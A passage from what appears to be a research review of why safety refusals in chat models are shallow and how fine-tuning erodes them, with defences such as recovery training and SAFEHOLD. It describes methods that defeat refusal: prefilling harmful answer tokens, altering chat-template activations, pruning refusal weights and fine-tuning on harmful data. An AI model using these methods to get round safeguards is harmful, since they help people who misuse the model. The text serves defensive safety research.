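The first two tokens of the refusal account for 94% of the loss and 84% of the push. The base model gives the whole refusal a probability of 0.14%. Raising the probabilities of the first two tokens to 0.99 each increases this to 67%, while raising those of the last three to 1 increases it only to 0.2%.

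*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If the base model gives every token after some position a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient from those positions is at most proportional to √ε, so with small enough training steps, the probabilities at those positions stay close to the base model's. Real models meet this condition only loosely. In Llama-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where the theorem's bound is too weak to be useful.

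At that level, the later tokens of a 300-token refusal could together push the model more than the opening does. But they mostly teach the wording of a refusal that has already begun, and that wording varies between examples. The opening pushes the model in the same way in almost every example, for the reason Labunets gives.

Another cause, according to Qi and colleagues, is that ordinary training contains almost no examples of how to continue after a harmful opening. People who write demonstrations do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it rarely trains on a harmful opening.

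This explanation works less well for DPO, where the rejected response is often a harmful answer and training covers all of its tokens. The gradient argument still applies, because pushing down a token that the model strongly expects also has little effect on its logit. Suppose an answer starts with "Sure" 50% of the time, and the harmful text then follows 90% of the time. Reducing the probability of "Sure" to 0.1% lowers the probability of the whole answer from 45% to 0.09%. But if an answer starts with "Sure", the harmful text still follows 90% of the time.

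*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect those tokens receive gradients from many terms of the loss. This would be true of any training text, which fits the similar concentration of change in the first words of answers in ordinary conversations.

### The role of the chat template

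The first word of an answer depends on activations at the end of the chat template. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied how six chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families use the template tokens between the request and the answer. When a request was harmful rather than harmless, many attention heads at the last position attended less to the request and more to the template. For example, one head in Llama 3 8B focused on the noun "tea" in a harmless request but on the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one.

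Leong and colleagues then tested which tokens supply the information that leads to refusal. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the values that attention heads read from either the request or the template with values from a harmless request. Replacing the template's values in a few heads moved the final activation substantially towards compliance. Replacing the request's values had much less effect in most models, even when done in many heads.

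The second test kept the template's original values, which already contained information from the harmful request, so it shows only that little of this information travels directly from the request to the last position. Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents harmfulness at the end of the request, so the template tokens probably collect that information and pass it on. The model can easily come to depend on these tokens during safety training because they appear in the same place in every example.

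When Leong and colleagues kept replacing the template's values throughout the answer, the models complied with harmful requests at least about as often as they did under specialised attacks. This included Llama 3 models that had resisted most of those attacks. The wording of the requests had not changed, so refusal depended heavily on a few fixed tokens in the template.

The models still represented harm after the answer had begun. In Llama 3 8B, probes fitted to the template tokens in the middle layers also distinguished harmful from harmless text in the first 50 tokens of answers. Leong and colleagues used such probes to monitor answers and added the harmfulness direction whenever a probe detected harm. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the success rates of three kinds of attack from 62–94% to 0–12%. The models therefore seem to keep recognizing harm after this recognition ordinarily stops leading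 to refusal.

### When an answer starts differently

Anything that makes the usual refusal opening less likely can weaken refusal, including the wording of a request, the settings that control randomness, and text already in the answer. Even if a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent samples will open differently.

In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2 7B chat produced harmful continuations 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. The rate was 57.0% with 40 tokens and 47.9% with 160. If safety training had changed only the opening, we would expect the rate to approach or exceed the base model's 68.6%. The chat model apparently still resisted somewhat after the first words.

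*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) found the same weakness in newer models. When the answer was prefilled with 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for most of the models tested, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of requests after 100 harmful tokens. Only a recognisable refusal within the next 50 tokens counted, so vague or useless continuations were scored as failures. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that recent open-weight models are still susceptible and that larger ones are no more robust. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most often.

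Zhang and colleagues restored many of these refusals without training. They took the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's answer and inserted them again in the middle of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. This agrees with Leong and colleagues' finding that the template links recognition to refusal, and suggests that the link can work at any point in an answer if these tokens are present.

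### Training a model to recover

If models fail because they never practise recovering from a bad start, training can supply the practice. Qi and colleagues gathered 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained Llama-2 7B chat to minimise

−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)

In half the examples, k was 0, which gave an ordinary refusal. In the rest, k was a random number from 1 to 100, so the harmful answer switched abruptly to a refusal. The training data also included ordinary instructions with the model's original answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

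The table shows the percentage of harmful continuations for different limits on k.

| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 tokens in place | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Training on openings of up to 25 tokens still halved the harmful rate with 160-token openings, so the models learned something more general than when to switch. But protection was strongest near the lengths used in training. The training also helped less against some other attacks. Harmful requests disguised as programming tasks succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%.

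Lyu and colleagues tested whether any extra safety training would have worked as well, and found that the improvement came from practising recovery. They trained two versions of Llama-2 7B chat on the same safety data, one with ordinary refusals and the other with answers that recover from a harmful opening. When an answer began with 25 harmful tokens, the first version gave harmful continuations 75.3% of the time and the second 3.8%.

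When the harmful text instead appeared partway through a refusal, the recovery-trained model failed 18.4% of the time after 25 harmful tokens and 34.3% after 100. Training with harmful text at varied points in the answer lowered these rates to 2.7% and 5.9%. A model can therefore learn to recover near the start of an answer without learning to recover as well at other points.

The effect of recovery training fades deeper into the answer but is still substantial well beyond 100 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues tested a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B after 500 harmful tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the original chat model.

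Other methods also reach later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much preference training lowers the log probability of each token in a harmful answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 for the baseline and 9.0 for a staged version of the training. A reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even the baseline's effect was not limited to the first few tokens.

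Some recent methods change where a model decides whether to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request in writing before deciding how to reply. The resulting divergence is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports high divergence throughout the reasoning and answers of safety-trained reasoning models, but little change on general data. Divergence only shows that two models make different predictions and, as Qi and colleagues note, doesn't show which model is safer.

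### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Later fine-tuning can also change the first words of the answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The gradients and the changes in probability were largest at the first few tokens.

On ordinary datasets, gradients were also largest on the first words of the answer, because the chat model gave high probability to friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" and the new examples went straight to the answer. Ten steps of fine-tuning on a dataset of dialogue summaries already raised the rate of harmful answers to 22.1%, compared with 25.5% after more than 600 steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that large updates to the friendly openings also disrupt the refusal openings.

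Their second remedy limits these updates by multiplying each token's gradient by

w = 2σ( β[log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)] )

where π₀ is the original chat model and π the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes a token more likely than the original did. If the probability has risen tenfold, w is 0.02 when β is 2 but 0.89 when β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also warmed up the learning rate, raising it gradually over the first ten steps. The table separates the effects of the two measures on the percentage of harmful answers.

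| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The constraint produced most of the improvement with harmful examples, and the warm-up helped only when combined with it. With dialogue summaries, the warm-up alone produced nearly all the improvement, so that case is weak evidence that protecting the first tokens in particular helps.

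Varying β, the strength of the constraint, gives better evidence. After training on harmful examples, the harmful rate was 86.2% with a weak constraint at every token and 0.5% with a strong one. But under the strong constraint the model learned almost nothing from mathematics data, scoring 2.1% compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Constraining mainly the first five tokens kept the mathematics score at 37.4%.

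The constraint works only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use it, so it suits companies that fine-tune models for customers but does not protect weights that anyone can download. The effects of recovery training are already in the model's weights. After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the recovery-trained Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it still did so for 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original.

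## What later fine-tuning removes and what it leaves

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model to adapt it to their own use. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this can weaken refusal even when the new data contains nothing harmful. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 7B chat for one pass over ordinary datasets: Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

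| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 7B chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2 7B chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning generally weakened safety more with higher learning rates and smaller batches. Mixing refusals into the new data helped only partly. Adding 250 refusal examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

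Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. Training on new material may overwrite what the network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or being helpful may conflict with being harmless. If the model has forgotten what makes a request harmful, its activations should no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If fine-tuning has only shifted the model toward helpfulness, that separation could survive while refusals decline. The two cases need different repairs, but they can't be distinguished by refusal rate alone. A model could also forget the link between harm and refusal while still recognizing harmful requests, so evidence that it recognizes them would rule out only one kind of forgetting.

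### Probes that stay fixed

Cao, Lyu and colleagues, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, looked for the separation in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train each model separately on 1,600 examples from each of five benign datasets, and fully fine-tuned two of the models on three of the datasets. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

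Before any of this training, they fitted linear probes to each original model at the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. A probe fitted afresh to each version could have succeeded by finding any direction that separated the two groups, even if training had moved the information into a form that the model's later layers could not use. A frozen probe succeeds only if the distinction remains in roughly its original form.

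An AUROC can miss a large change because it depends only on the ranking of the scores. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the groups:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation within the groups

Retention is d′ after fine-tuning divided by d′ before it. Suppose harmful requests originally score 10 on average and harmless ones score 0, the standard deviation is 1 in each group, and the threshold is 5. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 5, retention is 50%. The AUROC is still above 0.999, but the original threshold now misses half of the harmful requests.

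At the last token of the request, fine-tuning barely changed the separation between harmful and harmless requests. The AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 versions, and retention ranged from 97% to 113%. These versions include one of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In the versions that refused less, the activations moved by a median of about half the distance between the original harmful and harmless averages, but most of that movement evidently did not affect the separation.

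The result was different at the last token of the template. There, the 84 versions in which refusal weakened retained a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows the ranges for some of the models.

| Model | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, refusal weakened | Retention at request, all versions | Retention at template, refusal weakened | Retention at template, refusal held |
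|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 100–106% | 27–34% | 89–102% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 54–84% | 98–105% | 23–26% | – |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 100–107% | 44–49% | 69–96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 103–113% | 33–37% | 42–94% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 97–104% | 20–45% | 46–93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 100–102% | 57–76% | 88–99% |

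At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones stayed where they were. Where refusal had weakened, the gap between the two averages shrank to about 53% of its original size, the spread of scores grew by about 30%, and the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. But the AUROC at this token never fell below 0.981, so the model had not entirely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

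### How closely the loss follows refusal

Across all 138 versions, the Spearman rank correlation between the rise in harmful compliance and the share of the separation retained at the template's last token was −0.87. A value of −1 would mean that every version with a larger rise retained less. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less than every version that kept its refusal. The absolute level of retention is less informative. Some Gemma versions retained under half of the separation although their compliance had risen by no more than 8 points, while Qwen3 32B retained more than half in every version that refused less.

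The same pattern appears among individual requests. Each request can be placed on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered had a median of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were at 0.95. The original model's scores predicted poorly which harmful requests would be answered after fine-tuning, so these were not simply the requests that had been borderline in the original model.

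For example, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After training on Alpaca, it began to answer, and the request's position at the end of the template fell from 1.02 to 0.52. After the same amount of training on mathematics problems instead, it still refused, and the position was 1.01.

Some of the loss at this token has nothing to do with harm, because all fine-tuning on answers changes how the model computes the first word there. To measure the general effect, Cao and colleagues froze a second probe that detected whether a request was longer than the median for its group. Its retention at the end of the request was 99%. At the template's last token, the two probes compared as follows:

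| Frozen probe | Retention where refusal held | Retention where refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 87% | 38% |
| Request length | 72% | 58% |

Fine-tuning therefore makes information at this token harder to read in general. That does not explain the harmfulness result, because the model kept more of the harmfulness information than of the length information when it continued to refuse, and much less of it when it stopped refusing.

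Some of the remaining loss is information that is still present but arranged differently. Where refusal had weakened, new probes fitted to the fine-tuned models recovered 67% of the original separation, compared with 38% for the frozen probes. The outputs of the MLP modules lost the most, which fits the finding by Weng and colleagues that MLPs write most of the refusal signal.

In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template's last token had dropped to 50% after 25 of 200 training steps, close to its final 45%. Harmful compliance had risen by 9 points by then, out of an eventual 22. We would expect retention to fall first if the internal change caused the compliance, but this is weak evidence of causation because, with greedy decoding, a growing shift in the probabilities would not change the answers until a different opening became the most likely one.

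### What a surviving probe establishes

As with the probes on base models, the model may not use the information that can be decoded, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token. They also do not explain why benign training disturbs the step between the two tokens, which theories about curvature and routing try to explain.

The near-perfect figures at the request also depend on the prompts. On requests from unseen sources, where even the original models' probes were weaker, the models with weakened refusal retained a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts look alike, the figures were 96% and 80%, so the loss at the template was much smaller.

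Even in the original models, the threshold at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from the new sources. The threshold at the end of the template flagged 97% to 99% of those requests, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to sound harmful. It apparently responds largely to the model's inclination to refuse.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, raise a more basic doubt about the signal at the request. They tested 15 chat models on harmful and harmless requests that were reworded or placed in persuasive or deceptive framings. The signal at the end of the request was largely independent of whether the model refused, which supports the separation Zhao and colleagues proposed. But it became less accurate on the reworded prompts. In every model, a word-frequency classifier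 ranked these prompts by harmfulness better than Latent Guard, the monitor Zhao and colleagues built on this signal. Linear probes only matched classifiers that used a general-purpose sentence embedding, a vector summarising the text.

If an outside classifier can detect harm from the text as well as the probe can, the probe may be detecting little more than the request's topic and wording. A fine-tuned model has to keep representing those to answer anything. In that case, a probe that still works after fine-tuning is good evidence against wholesale forgetting, but weaker evidence that the model has kept a specific judgement of harm.

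### Why some benign data does more damage

In experiments by Cao and colleagues, the effect of fine-tuning on refusal depended heavily on the type of data. Across the seven models other than the mixture-of-experts one, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18, and on the programming instructions of Code-Alpaca in 15. The two task datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions), mostly left refusal within a few points of the original, except that GSM8K raised harmful compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed were as much as 26 points apart.

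A plausible reason is that instruction data looks more like harmful requests, which usually ask for a list, an explanation or a set of steps. Alpaca's examples ask for the same things, and every one teaches the model to comply. Mathematics problems have a narrow format, so a model can learn to solve them without becoming more likely to comply with other requests. *DataShield* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It scores each benign example by how far the example shifts the model's activations along a direction for compliance. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples weakened safety most in nearly all its comparisons, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones left models safer than they were originally.

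Disturbing the first words of the answer does not seem to be enough to remove refusal. In the versions that kept refusing, fine-tuning still moved the activations at the template's last token by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but most of that movement did not bring harmful requests closer to harmless ones.

Other explanations concern different properties of the data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes the damage to similarity between the new data and the original safety-training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most harm. A mathematical format cannot be enough to cause the damage by itself, since fine-tuning on GSM8K left refusal largely intact in seven of the eight models.

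*DataRx* (2026) found that training on task-specific data can also weaken safety, depending on the model and the learning rate. It suggests that earlier studies underestimated the risk because they used low learning rates and models with stronger initial safeguards. Cao and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their LoRA runs, so their results don't show how far the advantage of task data extends.

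### Fine-tuning on harmful data

Zhao and colleagues found that training a model on harmful requests with compliant answers left the harmfulness signal at the end of the request largely unchanged, even though such data directly contradicts the model's safety training. They suggest that fine-tuning acts on representations of refusal that many kinds of request share, whereas representations of harmfulness differ more between categories. This would explain why training on one kind of harm can weaken refusal of others.

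*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* applied frozen probes to six chat models after training each on 100 harmful examples. The probes read the template's last token, according to Cao and colleagues. The AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so the ranking mostly survived. However, the original threshold's accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests, where guessing would give 50%. The pattern resembles the change after benign training at the same token, though the lowest AUROC is well below the 0.981 that Cao and colleagues found.

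The study also tested whether the damaged models could still produce refusals. At one layer, it replaced the damaged model's activations with the original model's, both while reading the request and while writing every word of the answer. From a certain depth onwards, this restored refusal, even though the later layers kept their altered weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the transition came at layer 15 of 32. The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when given the right input. But the transplanted activations already contained the original model's preparation to refuse, so the experiment does not show that recognition alone is enough.

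Refusal can also break at layers other than those where the transition first appeared. When the researchers froze the first 18 layers of Llama and repeated the harmful training, the model still stopped refusing, and the transition moved to layers 27 and 28.

Harmful training may also change the refusal directions themselves. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked these directions in Llama 3.1 8B during training on ten harmful examples and found that they drifted and that activation along them weakened. The paper concludes that generic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of safety. In the benign experiments, the original refusal direction kept a median of 43% of its separation where refusal had weakened, while the harmfulness direction from the end of the request kept all of its own.

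### A repair that protects the response

If recognition survives, a repair can concentrate on what the model does with it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, built a method on this idea for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. Their method, SAFEHOLD, adds two terms to the training loss at every step:

L = L(customer data) + 0.6 L(first word) + L(refusal)

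Both new terms use the same eight harmful prompts, which the company chooses in advance. L(first word) keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer close to the original model's by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. L(refusal) trains the model to complete a refusal, and is the average of −log p over every token of a fixed two-sentence refusal.

Tian and colleagues tested SAFEHOLD on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 300 harmful examples as the customer data. They then measured how often the models complied with requests for malicious code, averaged over three benchmarks.

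| Training | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None (original chat models) | 52.03% |
| Harmful data only | 95.08% |
| With the first-word term | 71.91% |
| With the refusal term | 43.34% |
| With the first-word term and only the first token of the refusal | 61.68% |
| With both full terms (SAFEHOLD) | 23.05% |

The best of five competing methods reached 47.37%. SAFEHOLD models refused only 2.73% of harmless XSTest prompts, so they had not learned to refuse everything. They also solved more programming problems than the undefended models, 48.41% compared with 38.17%.

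In the table, protecting only the first token of a refusal worked much less well than protecting the whole refusal, which suggests that training on harmful data damages more than the opening. Tian and colleagues saw this directly in a Qwen coding model after harmful training. The model assigned a probability of at least 90% to a refusal opening for 32 requests, but 22 of them still led to harmful content. By contrast, the experiments on shallow safety alignment showed that a refusal opening usually leads to a refusal in a base model.

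Eight prompts reduced compliance with hundreds of new harmful requests without causing much refusal of harmless ones. Eight prompts could hardly teach a model what counts as malicious code, which suggests that the models applied a distinction they already had. This is indirect evidence that the surviving information is usable. The probes by Tian and colleagues still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers of three models that complied almost every time, but they add less evidence because the researchers fitted them again after the harmful training.

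Models defended with SAFEHOLD complied with harmful requests less than half as often as the models they started from, so SAFEHOLD did more than preserve the original behaviour, and part of its benefit is extra refusal training. Protection varied across models, and DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral still complied with 25% to 45% of harmful requests on each benchmark.

The results were also sensitive to the weight on the refusal term. Doubling it raised DeepSeek-Coder's average compliance from 34.75% to 59.19%, and halving it raised compliance to 69.65%. Some of this variation could be chance, because the ablation runs used a single random seed. The default weight was also the one that performed best on the test benchmarks. Like the constraint on the first tokens, the method works only while the company controls the training.

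## Why small weight changes undo refusal: competing explanations

A chat model can largely stop refusing after a few dozen training steps on harmless data, even though frozen probes that read its activations at the end of a request still detect harm. There are at least four competing explanations. Refusal may depend on a small set of weights, or the curvature of the training loss may push weight updates into directions that refusal depends on. Training may instead disturb the late layers that turn recognition of harm into refusal, or the model may drift back towards what it learned from its much larger pretraining data. More than one explanation could be true, but each predicts different results when researchers protect or restore particular parts of a model.

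### A small set of weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2 7B-chat and 13B-chat that matter for refusal and little else. They scored each weight w by |w · ∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much the loss L on a set of answers would change if w were set to zero. They calculated one score from refusals of harmful requests and another from answers to ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high only for refusals.

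Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero nearly ended the 7B model's refusals. Its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each weight matrix (about 2.5%) had a similar effect. In one case, the model stopped refusing 71% of harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

The case in which accuracy did not fall is better evidence than the first result that some directions are specific to refusal. Random guessing would score about 37.5% on the six tests used in the first result, so a fall from 58% to 50% loses about two fifths of the accuracy above chance. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer was useless.

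When the researchers removed the top-scoring weights for refusal without excluding those needed for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Many of the weights that matter most for refusal evidently support ordinary language as well.

If fine-tuning undoes refusal by changing the safety weights, freezing those weights should preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B chat on small numbers of Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

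| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped substantially only when fine-tuning used ten examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Another possibility is that training changes earlier layers, which changes the input to the frozen weights, so they no longer have the same effect. Either way, the fact that deleting a few weights can destroy refusal does not show that fine-tuning destroys it by changing those weights.

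*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tests a related idea in five Llama and Qwen models. For each model, it finds the strongest directions in the weight update from alignment or from safety training alone. It then trains the model further on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and measures how much of each new update lies along those directions. The share was about the same for both kinds of data, and about the same as for random directions.

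The strongest directions had more effect on behaviour than random ones. Keeping only the part of a mathematics update along these directions preserved more of the accuracy gain than keeping an equally large part along random directions. But keeping only the part of a harmful update along these directions also preserved more of the harm. When the training data was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, removing this part of the update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy.

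If alignment and harmful training acted on a dedicated safety subspace, their updates should overlap more with each other than with the mathematics update. But when the three were compared, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. When safety training alone replaced alignment in the comparison, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most.

This does not refute Wei and colleagues, because the two studies examine different parts of the weights. This one looks at the strongest directions of an update, while Wei and colleagues looked at what remains after setting aside everything that ordinary tasks need. They also found that the most important weights for refusal are shared with other abilities. Together, the studies suggest a practical problem for defences, because protecting only the small remainder does not preserve refusal and protecting the shared directions interferes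 with learning.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* makes a similar claim about activations, based on the finding that activations for harmful prompts and mathematics prompts vary along overlapping sets of directions. This is compatible with the success of linear probes, which need only one direction that separates the two groups.

### Curvature and the fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning updates for an unrelated task may well start out almost at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions in a model's weights, but do not stay that way. They should be almost at right angles at first because the model has billions of weights and only a small set of safety-sensitive directions.

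An example with two weights shows the idea. Suppose a matters for the new task, b controls refusal, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

L = −a − c·a·b

The gradient with respect to b is −c·a, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only a. Once a has grown, the gradient with respect to b is no longer zero and training begins to move b too. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about ct²/2. If moving b costs ½λb² in safety, the cost is

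½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time therefore makes b four times as large and the cost 16 times as large. If training had pushed b directly from the start, b would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the time would only have quadrupled the cost.

For a full model, let θ be all the weights, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. With very small steps,

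θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + …

Springer and colleagues approximate how much a weight change Δθ degrades safety by ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's predictions on safety data. Even if the initial fine-tuning gradient g has no component in the sensitive directions, the gradient can gain one as the weights move. The vector Hg describes this change, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. If Hg has a component in the sensitive directions, movement along them grows as t² and the degradation as t⁴, where t is training time.

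The proof requires three conditions:

- F has high curvature in a few directions and very little elsewhere.
- The initial gradient is almost at right angles to those directions.
- Hg has a component in them, which must be at least γ after weighting by F.

It also assumes smooth functions, continuous training without random batches, and a starting model that is already optimal on the safety data, although an appendix relaxes this last assumption. The law applies only early in training, once the t² movement is larger than any small direct movement and before higher-order terms matter.

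The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the loss of safety subtracts an error that can grow as t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could outweigh the t⁴ effect the proof is meant to establish. Assuming that F is exactly zero along the initial gradient would remove the t³ terms, but the published conditions only make the curvature there small. The fourth-power law is therefore better treated as a prediction to test than as a theorem.

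The experiments by Springer and colleagues do not test it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from each finished update. With full fine-tuning, training on harmful answers, bad medical advice or risky financial advice generally produced higher scores than training on dialogue summaries or mathematics. But 100 Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale without a clearly higher overlap score. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

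The score measures where training ended, so it can't show whether curvature caused that result. Measuring Hg would have been more direct, but the researchers thought it would take too much computation. They also describe safety loss as inevitable under their conditions, yet after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, Llama's harmfulness was 1.10, slightly below its starting value. Those runs may not have met the conditions.

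The timing of the damage is indirect evidence that the fourth-power law does not describe the whole course of training. In the benign fine-tuning runs by Cao and colleagues that weakened refusal, about two fifths of the eventual rise in harmful compliance came in the first eighth of training. Under a fourth-power curve, only about 0.02% of the damage would have occurred by then. However, compliance is not the same as the safety cost in the theory, and the law might still hold for the first few steps.

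### Routing through the late layers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that benign training leaves a model able to recognize harm but disrupts the layers that turn that recognition into a refusal. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct additional safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, which reduced the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to between 60% and 86%.

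To locate the damage, they measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each block of weights. A high value means some small change to those weights would strongly affect refusal. Additional safety training lowered sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Benign fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in the last MLP matrix of the final layer, while sharpness in the middle layers fell further. In a comparison model trained on science questions, sharpness for the correct answers rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

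The sharpness calculation could explain much of this. It uses a Fisher matrix built from the gradient of the log probability of a refusal. That gradient is small when a refusal is already likely, and the matrix depends on its square, so raising the probability of a refusal word from 0.9 to 0.99 could lower sharpness about a hundredfold. Safety training would then lower sharpness just by making refusals more likely, and benign training would raise it by making them less likely, so the rise could be a consequence of lost refusal rather than its cause. This doesn't explain why the rise appeared only in late layers, which makes its location more informative than its size.

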